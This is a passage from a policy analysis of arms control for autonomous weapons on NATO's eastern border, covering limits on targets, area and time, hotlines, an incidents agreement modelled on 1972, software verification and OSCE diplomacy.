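
| Case | Existing law | With the ICRC's two rules |
|---|---|---|
| The drone sent to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia | Depends on whether the station served the army | Forbidden, because a petrol station is not military by nature |
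| The reported Ukrainian test against soldiers near Bakhmut | Disputed | Forbidden |
| A munition that looks for tanks in an empty wood | Probably lawful, with limits on time and area | Still possible |
| An interceptor that attacks military drones | Usually lawful | Still possible |

The biggest advantage of such rules is that violations would be easier to prove. In the petrol station case, investigators wouldn't have to find out whether army lorries refuelled there or what the operators knew about it. They could establish that the state had broken the treaty by showing that the software was searching for propane tanks and selected its own target, though convicting an individual would still require proof of intent.

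The rules would weaken NATO less than a complete ban would, since it could still use autonomous weapons against drones and tanks. But a person would have to approve strikes on Russia's small infantry groups, and Estonia or Latvia might not have enough operators to do this during a large attack.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrain only the governments that obey it, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Russia never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. Mines are a crude kind of autonomous weapon, so these five governments have already rejected one ban on such weapons and would be unlikely to accept another that did not bind Russia.

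Compliance is also harder to check than it was for mines, which an inspector can count in a depot. Russia could sign a treaty, keep target-selection software ready and install it at the start of a war.

The withdrawals from the mine treaty show one benefit of rules that states formally join. Each country had to give six months' notice, so its neighbours knew in advance that it was leaving. States don't have to give notice of a software update that reduces human control over a weapon.

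A treaty without Russia would do little about Russian drones, but it could give European allies a shared rule on which targets a machine may attack. NATO members have different rules about when a sensor may trigger a weapon, and a shared rule would make it easier for Lithuania to send Poland tracking data on a target. It would also close some of the gaps in the EU's funding ban, because it would apply to every munition the participating countries used, whoever had paid for the software. The allies could agree on such a rule without waiting for the talks in Geneva, but it would have to be stricter than NATO's current principles, which each government interprets for itself.

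## Limits on use and confidence-building between rivals

An army can restrict its own autonomous weapons without a treaty by changing their design or the orders under which soldiers launch them. Rival armies can also agree on how to handle incidents, though this is much harder if neither can see what the other's software does.

### Which limits work under jamming

The December 2025 draft from the Geneva talks listed limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks, as well as a way to deactivate the weapon. Blanchard and colleagues also list geofencing, or programming a weapon with boundaries it must not cross. Jamming can block an order to abort, but it doesn't stop a clock on the drone from enforcing a time limit.

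| Measure | Failure it addresses | Does it work under jamming? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow target types, such as tanks only | The software attacks civilian vehicles because its category is too broad | Yes, but the detector can still mistake a tractor for a tank |
| Limited area | The drone attacks somewhere its commander never assessed | Only if the drone can find its position without satellite signals |
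| Limited duration | Civilians arrive, or a ceasefire begins, after launch | Yes |
| Limited number of attacks | Many drones make the same mistake | Yes, if the army applies the limit before launch |
| Abort command | The operator notices a mistake after launch | Not by radio, but a fibre-optic cable would carry it |
| Self-destruction or disarming after a set time | A lost drone keeps searching, or leaves a live warhead on the ground | Yes, if the mechanism is reliable |
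| Stored records | Investigators can't establish how the weapon came to attack its target | Yes at the launch site, but the explosion may destroy records on the drone |

A one-way drone attacks only once, so a limit on the number of attacks has to apply to the number of drones launched. If an army launched 1,000 drones in batches of 20 and used a reconnaissance drone to check each batch's results before launching the next, a shared software fault might cause only about 20 wrong attacks before someone stopped the launches. An army under heavy attack may not have time for these checks.

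The CCW's 1996 rules on mines set a precedent for requiring weapons to destroy themselves. At least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must leave no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. Russia and the United States both accepted these limits. A drone would need a limit in minutes, and disarming the warhead may be safer than detonating it over a village.

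A rule that drones must break off whenever they lose their link would partly replace the abort command. But any jammer could then defeat the drones, so many armies would refuse the rule. A short time limit is a reasonable compromise because it caps how long a drone can search when nobody can stop it.

### One munition on the Estonian border

Suppose an Estonian crew launches a loitering munition 12 kilometres from the Russian border. It flies at 100 kilometres an hour, has enough battery for 40 minutes and attacks any soldier or military vehicle its detector recognises. The army then imposes these limits:

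- The munition may attack only tanks and other tracked armoured vehicles.
- It may search only a stretch of road and woodland between four and eight kilometres from the launch site, which civilians have left.
- It disarms itself six minutes after launch.
- An officer may launch four at a time, and someone must check the results before the next four.
- The operator can cancel the attack while the link works, but the munition continues if the link fails.
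- The crew stores the order, the settings, the software version and any video.

On a full battery, the munition could fly about 67 kilometres, which would take it 55 kilometres into Russia. In six minutes, it can fly only 10 kilometres, or 12 with a 20-kilometre-an-hour tailwind. The six-minute timer therefore keeps it out of Russia even if false satellite signals defeat the geofence.

| Situation | Without the limits | With the limits |
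|---|---|---|
| False signals send the munition towards Russia | It could attack deep inside Russia | It disarms before crossing the border |
| Civilians flee in an army lorry | It may attack the lorry | It attacks only if the detector mistakes the lorry for an armoured vehicle |
| A ceasefire begins ten minutes after launch | It may search for another 30 minutes | It disarmed four minutes earlier |
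| Every munition has the same fault | All those launched may attack wrong targets | At most four do so before someone checks |
| Three Russian soldiers walk through the wood | It may attack them | It can't select them |
| A tank crew surrenders while the link is jammed | It may attack the tank | It may still attack the tank |

Under these limits, covering the road for an hour would take 17 munitions instead of two, because each one needs almost two and a half minutes to reach its search area and then has about three and a half minutes to look for tanks. The crew could avoid using most of the extra munitions by launching only when a sensor reports armoured vehicles, but Russian infantry could still walk past. Under pressure, a commander would be tempted to lengthen the timer.

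### Exercises, doctrine and zones

Estonia's limits would prevent some accidents even if Russia didn't know about them. To reassure Russia, Estonia would need *confidence-building measures*, which the UN's disarmament research institute describes as tools for reducing ambiguity and mistrust between states (UNIDIR, 2023).

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) recommends basing such measures on things a rival can observe, including a drone's position, movements, markings and broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons. A rival can't readily tell whether a person is controlling the drone or how it will respond to an attack.

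Notice of an exercise could include the dates, the area, the number of armed drones and what the drones do if they lose their communication links. The OSCE's Vienna Document 2011, a set of political commitments on military transparency, requires 42 days' notice of large exercises. Its main thresholds are 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces, so an exercise with 5,000 attack drones and 600 soldiers could fall below all of them. Miotto argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states should draw on the document for measures on military AI. States could check a threshold for armed drones in the air fairly easily with radar and observers, although the observers couldn't tell which drones were selecting their own targets.

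Governments could also explain their doctrine, including when a weapon may fire by itself. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) suggests that states could declare that their autonomous systems will fire only if someone fires at them first. One unprovoked shot would disprove such a declaration, whereas outsiders cannot check a promise that a person approves every shot. However, a rival can exploit announced restraint. If Russia knew that Latvian interceptors always turned back at the border, it could keep its drones just on the other side.

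Limits that apply to marked zones are easier to check. If both sides kept armed drones out of a ten-kilometre strip along the border, a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would need almost seven minutes to cross both strips. But such a ban conflicts with NATO's plan for an uncrewed zone at the border, and it would cover a larger share of small countries' territory than of Russia's. A more acceptable rule might allow armed drones in the strip but keep them on the ground in peacetime.

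### Hotlines for drone incidents

In the hypothetical Latvian incident, the interceptor crosses the border only 45 seconds before it destroys the Russian helicopter, so a call between capitals would come too late. A useful hotline would have to connect the two countries' air defence centres, be staffed at all hours and use a message format agreed in advance. The message would give the drone's last position, course and weapons, state that nobody controls it and invite the other side to shoot it down.

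A warning before the strike is also more believable than an explanation afterwards, because a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to help its target stop it. Each side could test the line with regular calls and compare the time of a warning with its own radar records.

Fujimoto and Benz warn that a government may be unable to convincingly explain an AI failure or guarantee that it won't happen again. They want rivals to set up communication protocols before deploying autonomous weapons.

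The United States and Russia have some channels to build on. In 2022 they opened a line between their militaries to avoid clashes over Ukraine, and their defence ministers spoke the day after the 2023 drone collision over the Black Sea. In February 2026 they agreed to resume a high-level military dialogue that had stopped in 2021. These contacts may help after an incident, but they are too slow for a Latvian or Russian officer who has less than a minute to act.

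The Baltic states also need a way to contact Ukraine quickly, since many of the drones that strayed into their airspace in 2026 were Ukrainian. Ukraine has good reasons to keep its attack routes secret, but it could report that a drone had gone off course if it was still in contact with the drone.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in May 1972, after years of dangerous encounters between their warships and aircraft. Crews had to avoid collisions, keep clear of the other navy's formations and refrain from simulated attacks. The two governments also promised to give notice of dangerous activities and to meet regularly to review incidents. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or weapons, so it required no inspections. According to CNAS's 2024 report, collisions and near-collisions became fewer and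 less severe, although Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s.

The 2021 CNAS report proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model. Other states could see whether a drone followed the rules even though they couldn't read its code. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that this is a good time for such an agreement, because the technology is mature enough for military use but its future form can still be influenced.

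The 1972 agreement does not protect drones as it does crewed aircraft. Before that collision, the Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of the American drone. According to CNAS (2024), these actions would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement also applies only to the high seas and the airspace above them. A closer precedent for NATO's land border is the 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, which covers accidental entry into the other side's territory and interference with its command networks.

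A version for the eastern border might contain the following rules. The distances and times are illustrative.

| Rule | How a rival could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne armed drones stay five kilometres from the border in peacetime | Radar and acoustic sensors | False satellite signals can push a drone across |
| Drones keep 500 metres away from crewed aircraft | Radar and cockpit video | Small drones are hard to track |
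| Drones that lose their links turn away from the border | Watching what they do when a link fails | Such cases may be rare |
| Neither side diverts drones into a third country | Locating the transmitter | Russia uses jamming to protect itself from Ukrainian drones |
| Each side reports a loss of control within 30 seconds | Comparing the call with radar tracks | The operator may not notice in time |
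| Officers meet every six months to compare records | Matching both sides' logs | Either side can forge its own |

The rule on diverting drones is the most relevant to the 2026 incursions, if Russian electronic warfare caused some of them. Russia would also be least likely to accept this rule during the war.

Agreements of this kind rarely stop deliberate acts. According to the 2024 CNAS report, one would probably not have prevented the Black Sea collision. The report also describes how India and China fought deadly clashes from 2020 despite several border agreements. Those agreements may still have saved lives, because restrictions on weapons led the soldiers to fight with fists and clubs. But a violation of such an agreement during a crisis could give the other side an excuse to escalate.

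Under the CNAS proposal, either side could suspend most of the rules at any time. This makes the agreement weaker but easier to sign, and a formal suspension would at least warn the other side that the drones might behave differently.

### Checking a software setting

None of those rules establishes whether a person approves each attack. Older arms control treaties could often rely on physical measurements, but no comparable instrument exists for AI. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from the outside, so inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

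Inspectors could check whether a drone runs an approved version of its software by comparing cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the files. If 5% of a large stock ran a different version, a random check of 60 drones would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the army could replace the software once the inspectors leave. If installation takes five minutes per drone, 20 technicians could update 1,000 drones in just over four hours. The hash also doesn't reveal what the approved version does, and few armies would let a rival study their targeting code.

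Hardware gives longer-lasting evidence. A drone with neither an antenna nor a fibre-optic cable can't receive an order to abort, so inspectors could enforce a rule that every armed drone must have a link. They could even check wreckage for a link, as the investigators in Zaporizhzhia did, although finding one wouldn't prove that anybody used it.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure hardware built into military systems might one day verify their behaviour. The paper calls this speculative and notes that a government could stop the verification at any time. The arrangement might still hold if both governments wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other withdrew, which would require detecting the withdrawal before the converted drones were launched.

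### Guardrails for nuclear weapons

The European Leadership Network recommends that states never give machines the authority to launch nuclear weapons and that people oversee the identification of nuclear targets. It also recommends that autonomous systems connected to nuclear command have fail-safes against unauthorised or mistaken actions. It wants adversaries to test direct lines of communication before a crisis and to pledge not to attack each other's nuclear command systems.

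A rival would notice an attack on a command centre or warning radar, but it couldn't see whether a computer had launch authority. To check launch authority, the framework relies on states to assess themselves, for example by asking how openly they have explained their fail-safes to adversaries, and a dishonest government could rate itself highly.

The pledge against attacking nuclear command systems is the most relevant to autonomous drones, because it would commit states to programming the drones not to attack such sites. But it would protect Russia's warning radars only if it included countries without nuclear weapons, such as Ukraine, which may be unwilling to rule out targets it thinks help Russia fight the war.

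### An OSCE declaration on human control

Nadibaidze proposed that OSCE states start by exchanging information on military AI, then adopt a political declaration or a guide to best practice on human control. Either could become part of the Vienna Document or come from a new working group. She hoped that focusing on human control would avoid the dispute over definitions that was delaying the Geneva talks. The OSCE also includes both Russia and the United States, and has already agreed on confidence-building measures for cyber security.

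The OSCE has discussed the subject several times since 2021:

- In May 2021, before Nadibaidze's essay came out, its Forum for Security Co-operation discussed new kinds of warfare. Vestner (2021), in *The OSCE's Potential to Reduce Uncertainty regarding the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, outlined what the organisation could do.
- In November 2024, member states and Asian partners discussed the results of a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, according to the OSCE (2024).
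- In February 2025, the Forum held a dialogue on the responsible military use of new technologies. The OSCE's *Journal of the 1099th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* lists the war in Ukraine twice on the same agenda, once as Russia's "war of aggression" and once as a "special military operation".
- In May 2026, Switzerland, which chaired the OSCE that year, held a technology conference in Geneva with participants from 50 member states. The Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship's *Anticipating Technologies* (2026) describes sessions on quantum computing, water and energy, AI for conflict prevention, and practical uses of technology. None was about autonomous weapons.

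None of these meetings produced a commitment to human control over weapons, and the OSCE is now struggling to function. Ministers meeting in Lugano in December 2026 failed to agree on a country to succeed Switzerland as chair in 2027. A Swiss official warned that without a chair there would be "no more decisions and no more dialogue" (Ziegler, 2026). Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, said that the organisation was losing its purpose, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026). Member states can still reach consensus on some matters, as they did a week before the meeting when they adopted the 2027 budget (OSCE, 2026).

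Even a well-functioning OSCE would have trouble producing a useful declaration. Russia has already accepted a text in Geneva that affirms human control, so a general declaration would add little. It might also give false reassurance, because Russia could claim that the drone in Zaporizhzhia complied with it. Russia would probably block a declaration with specific limits on time, area or targets, since it wants each state to choose its own methods of control.

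States could act without Russia. In February 2025, 27 countries endorsed a declaration in Paris on human control over weapons that use AI, as the EU (2025) told the Forum. But repeating this at the OSCE would mean leaving out Russia, whose inclusion was Nadibaidze's main reason for choosing the OSCE.

A more modest step would build on the OSCE's Code of Conduct. Paragraph 24 requires states to guard against the "accidental or unauthorized use of military means", which should include an interceptor that crosses a border after losing its link. Member states answer a yearly questionnaire about the Code. Willing governments could use it to explain how their drones behave when they lose their link, and they would not need Russia's consent to do so.

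The OSCE may be more useful after a ceasefire in Ukraine. Vindobona's *Swiss Diplomacy Faces Tough Test This Year* (2026) says that Switzerland wanted to prepare the organisation for that period. The OSCE monitored the earlier ceasefire in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, partly with its own drones, although jamming and gunfire often disrupted the flights. If a new ceasefire banned all armed drones within 20 kilometres of the front, monitors could report violations without knowing whether a person or a machine was choosing the targets. Russia would have a reason to agree, because the ban would restrict Ukraine's drones too.
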